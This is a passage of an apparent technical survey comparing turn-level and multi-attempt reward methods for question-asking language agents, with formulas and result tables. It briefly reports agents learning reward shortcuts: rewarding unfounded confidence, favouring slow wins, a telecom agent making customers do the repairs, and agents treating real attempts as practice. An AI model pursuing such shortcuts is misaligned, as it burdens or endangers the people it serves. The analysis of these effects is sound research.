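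Auzina and colleagues also tested whether the method only makes existing successes more frequent, as Yue and colleagues worried reinforcement learning might. The ΔBelief agents stayed ahead of the imitation-only models at every number of attempts up to 128, but that comparison did not include StarPO. At eight attempts, the larger ΔBelief agent's lead over StarPO had shrunk to 4.8 points, so part of its advantage is that it more reliably finds what the StarPO agent finds occasionally.

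The ΔBelief agents did well on the transfer test. When the researchers extended games from 20 to 50 turns, the larger agent finished 26 percentage points ahead of the StarPO agent. In customer service, the larger agent led by 11.1 points and the smaller one by 5.1. In Murder Mystery, they led by 28.5 and 24.5 points. In a test of learning a user's preferences, the ΔBelief agents scored up to 15 per cent higher.

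For example, in a customer-service game about a vibrating car, the StarPO agent spent its turns guessing the car's make. Given the same fault, the ΔBelief agent asked on its fourth turn whether the vibration came from the engine, and it identified the damaged engine mount on its tenth.

### How heavily should belief count?

Training was stable when $\lambda$ was 0.05, worked best at 0.1, and collapsed at 0.5 or more. It probably collapsed because a change in log-belief has no upper limit. The raw changes ranged from about −22 to 24, so even at a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the reward for the largest increase was 2.4, more than the reward for winning. At 0.5, it would be 12.

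The rule that sets negative changes to zero, called clipping, also affects what the agent learns. Without clipping, the changes in an episode of $T$ turns add up to the total change in log-belief:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = \log b_{T+1}(s^*) - \log b_1(s^*)$$

An agent can't increase this total by lowering its belief in the true answer and then raising it again. Suppose the belief starts at 0.1, rises to 0.4, falls back to 0.1 and rises to 0.4 again. The unclipped changes in log belief are log 4, −log 4 and log 4, which add up to log 4. Clipping replaces the negative change with zero, so the total doubles to 2 log 4, although the agent ends with the same belief it had after the first turn.

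This matters because of a 1999 result described in *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024). Designers can add the change in a potential, a number attached to each state, to an agent's rewards without changing which policy is best. Unclipped belief rewards nearly fit this pattern, with log-belief as the potential, but clipped rewards do not. The unclipped rewards fall short only because the final log-belief remains in the total, as a bonus for ending the episode confident of the truth.

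Clipping can also reward confidence that has no basis in evidence. Suppose an agent facing sixteen equally likely animals raises its probability for the zebra to one half without learning anything, and spreads the rest evenly. If the secret is the zebra, its log-belief in the truth rises by 2.08. If not, its log-belief falls by 0.63. Averaged over all sixteen animals, the unclipped reward is −0.46, which discourages this unfounded confidence, while the clipped reward is +0.13, which encourages it.

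Clipping gave the most stable and successful training of the versions that Auzina and colleagues tried. Without clipping, large negative changes could outweigh the outcome reward. Squeezing the changes into a fixed range with the tanh function removed useful differences between questions.

Clipping may do little harm in this game, for two reasons. First, truthful yes-or-no replies never make a perfect reasoner less confident of the correct answer, so clipping matters only when the model misreads a reply or the simulator gives a wrong one. Second, ΔBelief-RL credits each turn only with its own change in belief. The turn that lowers belief from 0.4 to 0.1 gets no credit for the rise that follows, so the belief reward does not encourage an agent to lower its belief on purpose. Clipping would be riskier in a task such as diagnosis, where an accurate test sometimes gives a misleading result, or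 with a training method that also credits a turn for later gains.

### Counting the candidates that a reply rules out

ECHO does not need to read the model's beliefs. Nath and colleagues tested it in the Clue Selector Game, in which the agent has ten turns to identify a secret whole number between 1 and 100 (or up to 200 in testing). Each turn, the agent chooses one of five sources and asks it a question. The sources cover different properties, such as divisibility or range. GPT-4o-mini answers, a program removes every number the answer rules out, and the agent's prompt lists the rest.

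The main reward is the share of candidates that the turn removed. If $N_t$ candidates remain before turn $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \frac{N_t - N_{t+1}}{N_t}$$

The agent can also earn 0.05 for choosing a suitable source and 0.05 for asking a new question. It earns 1 for isolating the number, plus 0.1 for every unused turn, and loses 0.1 for repeating a question to the same source. Like ΔBelief-RL, ECHO compares each turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in the other rollouts.

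The GRPO baseline received the same rewards, but summed them over the episode and gave every turn the same advantage. The experiment therefore compares two ways of assigning credit and does not test turn-level reward against outcome reward. The trained agents have 1.5 billion parameters.

| Agent | Number isolated | Turns with a new question that removed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% |
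| GRPO on the episode's total reward | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no training on the game | 43.1% | 25.4% |

GRPO nearly doubled the success rate without reducing the share of useless questions. ECHO cut that share by half, so its agent clearly passes the informativeness test. The ECHO agent also discovered something close to binary search. If the answer to a question is "yes" for a fraction $p$ of the candidates, the question removes a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of them on average. This reaches its maximum of one half when $p$ is one half. Questions about ranges make it easy to split the candidates evenly, and they produced 61 per cent of the ECHO agent's clues, compared with 23 per cent of the GRPO agent's.

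Nath and colleagues' theorem describes what the baseline lacks. Suppose one rollout asks a good question and then a useless one, and another asks them in the opposite order. If both rollouts earn the same total, an estimate based only on the total has to give all four turns the same credit. If a good turn deserves +0.5 and a useless one −0.5, the best estimate for every turn is 0. In general, the smallest possible mean squared error is

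$$\mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{Var}(A_t \mid G)\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the true advantage of the turn and $G$ is the episode's total reward.

The theorem concerns single episodes. Over many of them, training on totals can still learn to prefer good questions, only more slowly.

The theorem's other part concerns agents that ignore replies. The researchers constructed a task in which the agent uncovers a hidden string of zeros and ones, and has to repeat each digit to see the next. An agent that uses the replies always succeeds, while one that ignores them has to guess each digit and, in the ten-turn version, has at most a 1 in 512 chance of success. This proves that using replies can be essential, but it doesn't prove that outcome reward can't teach an agent to use them.

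The size of ECHO's lead is partly due to a weakness in the baseline, which rewards each question by the share of the remaining animals it removes. Unlike bits, these shares do not add up to a fixed total over an episode. With sixteen animals, four questions that each halve the remaining animals earn 0.5 each, a total of 2. An agent that names animals one by one and is wrong every time earns more, because its fifteen wrong guesses add up to 1/16 + 1/15 + … + 1/2, or 2.38.

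The Clue Selector Game has the same problem. Suppose an agent reduces 100 candidates to one by removing an equal share each turn, and earns both small bonuses every time. It collects about 0.3 more by taking all ten turns than by taking seven, even counting the bonus for finishing early. So the baseline's reward slightly favoured slow wins. GRPO with outcome reward alone would avoid this and make a fairer comparison.

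Nath and colleagues acknowledge that ECHO's comparison is inexact once rollouts diverge. By turn 4, one rollout may have fifty candidates left and another three. On average, the best question removes half of the fifty candidates but only 44 per cent of the three. The agent that narrowed the list faster can therefore receive less credit for equally good play. Sin and colleagues' method, RLVB, avoids this by sampling several possible turns from the same point in an episode and comparing them with one another.

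The agent also doesn't have to track beliefs in the Clue Selector Game. A program updates the list of candidates, and the agent wins as soon as only one is left. ECHO can therefore reward a good question even if the agent would have misunderstood the reply. This removes one cause of self-locking, but the game doesn't train or test the agent's ability to interpret replies.

In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter agent had to build a block structure from three other agents' partial descriptions and could ask them questions. After training with ECHO, it completed more structures than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The main reward was for progress on the structure, so the result is weaker evidence that rewarding informative questions helps.

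### Rewarding each search

IGPO measures progress much as ΔBelief-RL does. After every search, a program adds a fixed statement that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the true answer, and calculates how probable the model finds that answer. If the answer $y$ has $L$ tokens, the gain from turn $t$ is

$$g_t = \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}, \qquad \ell_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid h_{t+1}, y_{<j})$$

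Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from producing larger rewards than short ones. The calculation adds less than 0.02 per cent to the time of a training step.

IGPO does not clip negative gains. It standardises the gains and the outcome rewards separately within each group, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then credits each turn with its own standardised reward $\tilde r_t$ and all the later ones:

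$$\tilde R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \tilde r_k$$

Wang, Dai and colleagues trained agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters that could search Google and take up to ten turns. The table shows average scores on seven sets of factual questions. The scores measure how much the words in an agent's answer overlap with those in the reference answer, and 100 is a perfect score.

| Reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
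| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Of the three studies, this one provides the clearest evidence that adding a turn-level reward to outcome reward helps, because the researchers used the same training settings for all three versions. The smaller model gained 16.6 points and the larger one 8.3. The larger model gained 11.0 points on questions that require combining several facts but only 4.6 on simpler ones, as one would expect if the reward improved the search itself. *TIPS* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from a related reward, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of exactly correct answers by 11.8 per cent relative to PPO.

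IGPO's agents also learned from information gain alone, whereas ΔBelief-RL collapsed when the belief-based reward was weighted too heavily. IGPO may have avoided this because it standardises the gains, which keeps a single large jump from overwhelming everything else.

Standardising also subtracts the group's average gain from each search's gain. If that average is positive, a search that makes less than average progress counts against the agent, even if it brought the answer closer. IGPO therefore has a kind of turn penalty, which could discourage an agent from making a last useful check.

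To test whether the agents' reasoning supported their correct answers, Wang, Dai and colleagues took questions that both the IGPO agent and the GRPO agent had answered correctly, removed the final answers and gave the remaining reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini could infer the right answer from 92.0 per cent of the larger IGPO agent's traces and 89.0 per cent of the GRPO agent's. The advantage is small, but it suggests that IGPO did not achieve its higher scores by encouraging unsupported answers.

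### When the true answer is missing or not unique

ΔBelief-RL and IGPO need the true answer, but only during training. ECHO's main reward needs a complete list of candidates and a program that works out which ones each reply rules out. Such a program is easy to write when the candidates are whole numbers, but not when they are possible causes of a customer's problem.

A single reference answer can also mislead training when other answers are valid. One of IGPO's training questions asked who wrote *Childhood*, a title that several authors have used. The agent found a correct author, Nathalie Sarraute, but the reference named someone else, so IGPO gave the search a gain of −0.81. GRPO would have marked the final answer wrong too, but IGPO also discouraged the search that found Sarraute. Wang, Dai and colleagues found many such questions in the training data. IGPO scored lower than GRPO on about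 3.6 per cent of test questions.

*Self-induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to assign credit to each turn without requiring the true answer. *InfoPO* (2026) doesn't require the true answer either, and rewards a turn according to how much the reply changes what the agent does next.

### Can the agent's beliefs be trusted?

Rewards based on the agent's own probabilities are only as good as those probabilities. If the agent fails to use a reply, its probabilities don't change and a good question earns no reward. In the toy model, an informative question earns $u$ bits on average, where $u$ is the chance that the agent uses the reply. So the reward for good questions still depends on belief tracking, as it does with outcome reward, but it is much less noisy.

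A model's probability for the answer can also rise for the wrong reason, such as when a search result mentions the right name in an unrelated context. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) therefore has a second model write an answer from the evidence, and rewards the searcher for improving that answer. This measures whether the evidence is useful to a reader, but the second model has to write a new answer after every search.

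All three methods reward the information an agent actually received rather than what it could have expected, so luck can affect the reward even when the agent's beliefs are accurate. This can affect performance, since Kriz and colleagues' agent did better on new animals, though not on celebrities, when the reward was averaged over possible replies.

### Questions that pay off later

A question can be valuable even if its reply reveals nothing about the answer. In Kriz and colleagues' 32-disease game, the best first test only shows which of the other tests will work. ΔBelief-RL's only credit for the progress such a test makes possible is the outcome reward, which every turn of a successful episode receives. ECHO would give no credit for that progress, because its bonus for isolating the answer goes only to the turn that does so.

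Suppose one agent starts with a preparatory test and gains 0, 2 and 1 bits over three turns, while another starts with an ordinary test and gains 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If training credits each turn only with its own gain, the ordinary first test scores higher, 1 bit to 0. The preparatory test scores higher, 3 bits to 2, if training also counts later gains, as IGPO does.

Adding later gains also makes the credit noisier, because a useless first question gets some credit if the agent is lucky on its third turn. *A²TGPO* (2026) keeps IGPO's sums but standardises each gain only against gains from the same turn number, and rescales the sums so that early turns do not receive larger updates just because more turns follow them. It outperformed its baselines on seven sets of questions with three starting models.

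### Information and the decision to stop

Rewarding progress doesn't necessarily teach an agent to wait until it has enough information. Sin and colleagues compared RLVB with a version of PPO in which the agent stated its beliefs before every action. A language model that knew the hidden answer scored those beliefs, which means it could reward a lucky guess. If an object is hidden under the fourth of several cups, an agent that names that cup without evidence scores well, while one that correctly says the object could still be under any of several cups loses credit.

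The judge's scores still helped. Accuracy was 13.0 percentage points higher on average than with PPO and outcome reward alone, though some of that improvement may have come from stating beliefs, which raised the accuracy of untrained models by 3.8 points. RLVB's accuracy was a further 9.3 points higher, and it used less computing.

On games like those in training, the agents trained with the judge still gave 59 to 94 per cent of their answers before the evidence was sufficient. That share was only 1 to 8 percentage points lower than for untrained models that also stated their beliefs. With RLVB, which directly rewards the decision to stop or continue, it was 35 to 43 per cent.

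## Does rewarding success over several attempts make agents explore?

Turn-level rewards directly reward an agent for what it finds out. Another approach rewards only results, but counts them over several attempts at the same task. When only one attempt counts, information helps only if the agent can use it before that attempt ends. If later attempts also count, the agent can gain overall by using an early one to learn. A bandit episode already works a little like this, because the agent can use the result of each button press to choose the next.

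Suppose an agent has to fetch a key from one of four rooms. The key is in the kitchen with probability 0.4 and in each of the other three rooms with probability 0.2. In one attempt, the agent can either search a single room or read a note that gives the key's location. If the agent fails, it starts again with the key in the same place. Success earns 1 on the first attempt and $\gamma$ on the second.

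| Strategy | One attempt | Two attempts, $\gamma = 1$ | Two attempts, $\gamma = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the likeliest room each time | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Read the note, then fetch the key | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

With one attempt, reading the note is worthless. With two, it is the better strategy whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

### Learning how to learn a task

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on a series of attempts at each of many different tasks. The agent's weights stay fixed during a series, so it can improve from one attempt to the next only by using its memory. For a language agent, that memory is usually text in its prompt about earlier attempts. Training reinforces good ways of tackling a new task. PAPRIKA had a similar aim, but it trained its model on separate attempts that the starting model had already made.

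Rewarding the whole series can still teach an agent not to explore. Suppose the agent in the example uses the note correctly with probability $u$ and otherwise searches the kitchen. Without a discount, reading the note raises the expected return only if $u$ is above one third. With $\gamma = 0.6$, $u$ must be above 0.78. If $u$ is below the threshold, training discourages the agent from reading the note, much as a turn penalty can discourage it from asking questions.

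In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) demonstrated this trap with small neural networks that were not language models. In one of their bandit problems, the first button always gives a reward of 0.5. The others give zero on average, but the best of them usually gives more than 0.5. Norman and Clune trained RL², an early meta-reinforcement learning method, on the total reward from 100 presses. In four of five training runs, it learned to press only the first button. When they cut that button's reward to zero, so that trying the others no longer meant losing reward on average, RL² explored well.

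Their own method trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploring policy is rewarded only for how well the exploiting policy does next, so it isn't penalized for a low immediate payoff. In the bandit problem, the method earned an average reward of 127.7, compared with 56.1 for RL². Language models can already make some use of what they read, which should make the trap less severe, but self-locking suggests that small models may not escape it entirely.

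### LaMer: three attempts with reflections in between

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* applies the idea to language agents with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task, always from the same starting position, and stops once it succeeds. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. Its prompt then includes the reflections and a record of the earlier attempts. LaMer also trains the agent to write the reflections, using the reward from the attempt that follows.

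An action at turn $t$ of attempt $n$ receives the return

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from turn $t$ to the end of the current attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward for a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The main experiments set the cross-attempt discount $\gamma$ to 0.6. If a success is worth 1 and the agent succeeds only on its third attempt, the first attempt receives 0.36 for that success and the second receives 0.6. The first attempt receives the same 0.36 whether the agent found something useful during it or was merely careless.

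The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GiGPO as the underlying algorithm. They compared the result with a model trained with GiGPO on single attempts, the best of four single-attempt baselines. The table shows the share of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
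| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Single attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | Single attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper, LaMer later solved 54 per cent of the boards it had failed at first, while the single-attempt agent later solved 6 per cent of the boards it had failed.

LaMer's lower first-attempt scores on Minesweeper and WebShop may result from exploration, or from less practice at first attempts. For each task, a training update used 24 separate attempts for the comparison method but eight series of up to three attempts for LaMer, so LaMer practised first attempts only a third as often. The first-attempt score was not lower when the Minesweeper experiment was repeated with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. LaMer scored 47.7 per cent on the first attempt, against 39.1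 per cent for the comparison method, and 65.6 against 42.2 per cent on the last.

A discount factor of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and WebShop, while Minesweeper benefited from a higher factor of about 0.9, which gives early attempts more credit for later success.

LaMer also led on harder versions of the games, by about 10 percentage points on Sokoban and 5 on Minesweeper with the largest number of boxes or mines tested. On ALFWorld, the household simulation, the researchers trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer completed 81.0 per cent of the tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2 per cent of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for single-attempt training. LaMer's training took about twice as long, because the agent has to finish one attempt before starting the next.

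### Seeking information or correcting mistakes?

In the main comparison, only LaMer could see its earlier attempts. The single-attempt agent started afresh each time. In an appendix experiment, the researchers gave that agent the same kind of memory. They also trained versions of LaMer that kept only the record of earlier attempts or only the reflections. These are the success rates within three attempts.

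| Agent | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt training, no memory | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| Single-attempt training, with memory | 47.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| LaMer, records only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| LaMer, reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| LaMer, both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Giving the single-attempt agent memory reduced LaMer's lead on Minesweeper from 19 points to 14, so most of the lead came from training. But the single-attempt agent had never practised writing or using reflections, so LaMer may have learned to use earlier attempts better without learning to make those attempts more informative.

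The whole board in Sokoban is visible from the start, so an attempt cannot uncover a hidden fact about the puzzle. LaMer's 12-point gain in Sokoban must therefore come from better planning and from correcting mistakes. The gain depended on reflections, since the version with records alone did worse than single-attempt training.

Minesweeper and WebShop hide information, and on both, the records alone were enough for LaMer to beat the single-attempt agent with memory. This fits the idea that a record is most useful when it contains facts the agent lacked. But the agent may have learned those facts without looking for them. Clicking on a mine ends the game but reveals where that mine is, and each board has only three, so an agent that plays to win every time and remembers its failures would also improve.

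The reflections were not always sound either. In a printed Minesweeper example, the agent recommends a square because it is not next to any opened square, then contradicts itself by noting that the opened square beside it shows a 2.

The researchers measured trajectory diversity as evidence of exploration. They sampled several attempts at each task, grouped identical attempts and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. The untrained model's attempts were the most diverse, followed by LaMer's and then the single-attempt agent's. But diverse attempts are not necessarily informative, and the untrained model solved only 4.5 per cent of Minesweeper boards on its first attempt. A test of information seeking would measure how much the first attempt revealed and whether the agent used that information in the second.

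### More direct tests

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, came closer to such a test. Their method, ORBIT, rewards the number of successes in three attempts and does not prompt for reflections. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five games, including Wordle and Minesweeper, and tested it on mazes and Mastermind, neither of which it had seen in training. By the third attempt, the model trained with ORBIT solved 55 per cent of the mazes, compared with 45 per cent after single-attempt training and 22 per cent for the untrained model.

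The gap was much larger on Mastermind, where ORBIT reached 59 per cent and single-attempt training only 21, below the untrained model's 27. Each attempt allowed just three guesses, too few to identify most codes, so success depended on carrying clues from one attempt to the next.

Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states an agent visited after a failure. In the second attempt, the untrained model visited 1.64 new states, the single-attempt agent 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69. This count reflects whether an agent tries something different, though a new state is not always informative. Ordinary single-attempt reward accounted for about four fifths of the increase over the untrained model, and rewarding several attempts added the rest.

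Ye and colleagues found a less favourable effect of single-attempt reward when agents had up to 100 steps to explore and no task to complete. They listed the places, objects and possible actions worth discovering in each environment and measured the share that the agent found. Training on task success lowered Qwen3-4B's average share from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. The two results are compatible because an agent can learn to try a different approach after failing at a task without learning to explore when it has no task.

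A chance to explore also did little for agents that had not learned to explore. After task-only training, Qwen3-4B completed 73.9 per cent of tasks without a free exploration phase and 73.5 per cent with one. When Ye and colleagues rewarded coverage in one of every six rollouts, success rose to 77.2 per cent without the phase and 79.5 per cent with it. This reward requires a list of what is worth finding, whereas LaMer and ORBIT require only a signal of whether the agent succeeded.

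The weakness may be partly due to model size. Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, covered 89.5 per cent of the list without this training, and its notes raised a Qwen3-4B agent's success by an average of 8.6 points.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of crediting an attempt for later success from the effect of practice at using earlier attempts. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates them by setting the cross-attempt discount to zero. Its search agent answers a question, reflects and tries again, without being told whether its answer was right. When each attempt earned full credit for later ones, a 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 46.0 per cent on seven sets of questions. With the discount at zero, the agent still practised repeated attempts, but each attempt earned credit only for its own answer.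 The average fell to 43.8 per cent, about the same as the 43.5 per cent for a single-attempt agent.

That is the clearest evidence that the credit itself matters, although the difference is small. It doesn't establish that the early attempts became more exploratory, because an early answer can also help by being easier to correct. When Xiao and colleagues removed the reward from the first two attempts to encourage exploration, the average fell to 44.2 per cent. But on a harder set of questions that required longer searches, the score rose from 41.3 to 43.2 per cent. Removing early rewards therefore seems to help mainly when there is a lot of information to find.

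Training over several attempts doesn't guarantee that an agent will use them well. *METTA* (2026) reports that agents trained with two earlier meta-reinforcement learning methods often took much the same paths through a maze from one attempt to the next. To help an agent improve between attempts, *Meta-TTL* (2026) instead optimises the prompt of a second model, which reads the earlier attempts and writes guidance for the next.

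### Learning an opponent's habits

In a game against another player, the hidden information can be how the opponent plays. Language models do not reliably try to find this out. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose one of two peers to do a job in each of 50 rounds. They usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one.

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended LaMer's approach to strategic play. Its agent, also based on Qwen3-4B, plays three games in a row against the same opponent and writes a reflection after each. It isn't told the opponent's strategy. In tic-tac-toe, the training opponents were a program that simulates possible continuations, players with preferred patterns of moves, and random players. In Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards, the training opponents were conservative, aggressive or in between.

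MAGE rewards improvement. If $R(\tau_n)$ is the result of attempt $n$, the reward for that attempt is

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1}), \qquad R(\tau_0) = 0$$

MAGE rewards each attempt by the change in result from the previous one, with a win worth 10 and a loss −10. An agent that loses and then wins gets −10 and +20, a total of 10. An agent that wins twice gets 10 and 0, the same total. Without a discount, only the last result would count, so the agent could use earlier games to probe its opponent without lowering its total reward. But MAGE uses a discount of 0.6, so the first result has a weight of 0.4 in the return for the first attempt, compared with 1 in LaMer.

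Yang and colleagues also compare each rollout only with others against the same type of opponent. Otherwise, a win over a random player would score as better play than a draw with a strong one. When they mixed opponents within a comparison group, success at tic-tac-toe fell from 67.2 to 54.7 per cent.

The table compares final success rates, including the researchers' own run of LaMer.

| Task | Single attempts (GiGPO) | LaMer | MAGE |
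|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| WebShop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |

Tic-tac-toe provides the best evidence that training over several games helps against an opponent. Kuhn poker provides almost no evidence because an untrained model with a standard prompt already scored 64.8 per cent, and Yang and colleagues put the highest possible score at 65.6 per cent.

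When Yang and colleagues tested LaMer on Sokoban and WebShop, it did worse than single-attempt training, which it had beaten by 12 and 14 points in the original study. They let the model reason at length before acting, unlike the original Qwen3 experiments, and other settings differed too. LaMer's advantage therefore seems to depend on the set-up. In a separate comparison of rewards, a LaMer-style reward produced almost no improvement from one WebShop attempt to the next, while MAGE rose from 66.4 per cent on the first attempt to 100 per cent. These are pass@k scores, so part of any rise comes from having more chances.

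MAGE also improved against a stronger version of the tic-tac-toe program, which is almost impossible to beat, raising its share of draws from 81.2 to 100 per cent over the series. Training against a single opponent gave slightly better results against that opponent, but the agent then took longer to reach 100 per cent against the stronger one.

It is less clear whether the agent learned to work out how its opponents play. In the printed tic-tac-toe example, it writes in its reflection that it should avoid illegal moves and start in the centre, which is good advice against any opponent. In the poker example, it considers which card the opponent might hold but draws no conclusion from how that opponent has played before.

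### When there is no second attempt

All these methods assume that the agent can start again. This is possible in Minesweeper, where a program can reset the board, but some tasks involve actions that can't be undone. A doctor seeing a patient for a second time can use the answers from the first appointment, but can't reverse a harmful treatment. An agent also can't start again after deleting the only copy of a file or sending a payment to the wrong account. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) lets agents return to an earlier point in the same attempt, but this too requires an environment that can restore its earlier state.

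Developers can still train an agent in a simulator that allows retries and then deploy it where it gets only one attempt. Only the first-attempt score then matters, and LaMer lowered it by 8 points on Minesweeper and 6 on WebShop with the Qwen model. Agents trained this way may also treat a real first attempt as practice. Norman and Clune warn that their exploring policy ignores penalties, so a robot cook trying a new recipe could endanger people or damage the kitchen. They suggest penalising unsafe actions during exploration too, but the designer must then know in advance which actions are unsafe.

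## Do agents learn to ask people clarifying questions?

A person's request often looks complete, so an agent may not realize that it needs to ask a question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. An agent that overlooks the second year has no reason to ask which one the user means. In twenty questions, by contrast, the agent knows from the start that it lacks the answer, and the other player knows it. Even in the customer-service games to which ΔBelief-RL's training carried over, the agent's job was to find a fault by asking questions.

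Questions also take up the person's time, and an agent trained only on results has little reason to save it. The telecom agent, for example, learned to make customers do the repairs. The reply may not help much either, because people sometimes don't know, don't care or answer indirectly. In a travel task from *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied this preference into a malformed search, while the trained one picked an itinerary that satisfied it.

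The agent therefore has to learn when to ask and what to ask. Suppose its best guess at the user's meaning is right with probability $p$, a question costs $c$, and the reply settles the matter with probability $h$. Asking changes the expected reward by

$$h(1-p) - c$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and the agent's guess is right half the time. A question that always resolves the uncertainty then raises the expected reward by 0.4, but the same question lowers it by 0.05 if the guess was already 95 per cent likely to be right. A vague question that resolves the uncertainty only one time in ten also lowers it by 0.05 when the guess is right half the time. An agent whose questions are this vague gets more reward by not asking, as in the toy model with a turn penalty.

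### Most models answer instead of asking

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant. More than half lacked critical information, yet the models they tested asked a question in fewer than 11 per cent of those cases. Larger models were not clearly better. Answering without asking may still have served some users well, since people can often correct a draft faster than they can answer questions about it. But there is no draft to correct when the agent books a flight or deletes a file.

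Prompting doesn't reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues tried two prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. When the prompt made the model ask before every answer, its score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 31 to 18 out of 100. When the prompt let the model choose, it asked for clarification on 33 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 41 per cent of the clear ones.

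### Rewarding replies that change the next action

Suppose an agent asks a traveller for the date, airport and budget, gets all three, and then makes a mistake with the booking tool. Plain GRPO gives its good questions no credit if all the other rollouts in the group also fail, and penalises them if any of the others succeeds.

*InfoPO* measured how often groups provided no signal early in training. All the rollouts in a group had the same outcome in 31 to 42 per cent of groups on two sets of tasks, and in 76 to 81 per cent on τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark. Its remedy is to credit a question if the reply changes what the agent does next. After an episode, the software calculates how probable the agent's next action was given the real reply, then replaces the reply with "No information found" and calculates it again. If the next action has tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, the reward for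 turn $t$ is

$$r_t^{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_t, a_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_t, a_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the placeholder. If the user says "Boston" and the agent then searches for flights to Boston, the search is much more probable with the reply than without it, so the question earns a reward. This happens even if the booking later fails. The extra calculation made training take about 1.6 times as long.

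A reply can also change the agent's next action for the worse, so InfoPO keeps the outcome reward and adjusts the balance between the two:

$$\hat{A} = A^{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s}{T}\right) A^{\text{info}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $T$ are constants. The information term's weight is largest, at $\beta/2$, when every rollout has the same outcome, and it shrinks as the outcomes diverge.

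The paper also proves that the expected information reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In practice the equality is only approximate, because the proof compares the real reply with an average over possible replies, while the training compares it with a fixed placeholder and averages over tokens.

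The researchers trained Qwen models with 7 and 4 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. In ColBench, the agent settles a program's requirements with a user and writes the code, and the table shows the share of hidden tests passed. For τ²-Bench, the table shows the average success rate across its three sections. RAGEN, Search-R1 and UserRL are training methods that score whole episodes.

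| Training | ColBench, 7B | τ²-Bench, 7B | ColBench, 4B | τ²-Bench, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 11.7% | 27.2% | 13.1% |
| RAGEN | 44.9% | 16.7% | 47.9% | 15.2% |
| Search-R1 | 45.7% | 13.5% | 46.7% | 14.7% |
| UserRL | 43.6% | 12.7% | 46.8% | 11.3% |
| Information reward only | 28.5% | 10.8% | 34.5% | 10.1% |
| InfoPO | 53.4% | 17.7% | 55.3% | 16.7% |

Methods that score whole episodes accounted for most of the improvement on ColBench, and InfoPO added 7 to 8 percentage points. On τ²-Bench, InfoPO led RAGEN by at most 1.5 points. No baseline differs from InfoPO only in lacking the information reward, so other differences may explain part of its lead. Training on the information reward alone gave worse results on τ²-Bench than no training, which suggests that agents can learn to act on replies without getting closer to what the user wants.

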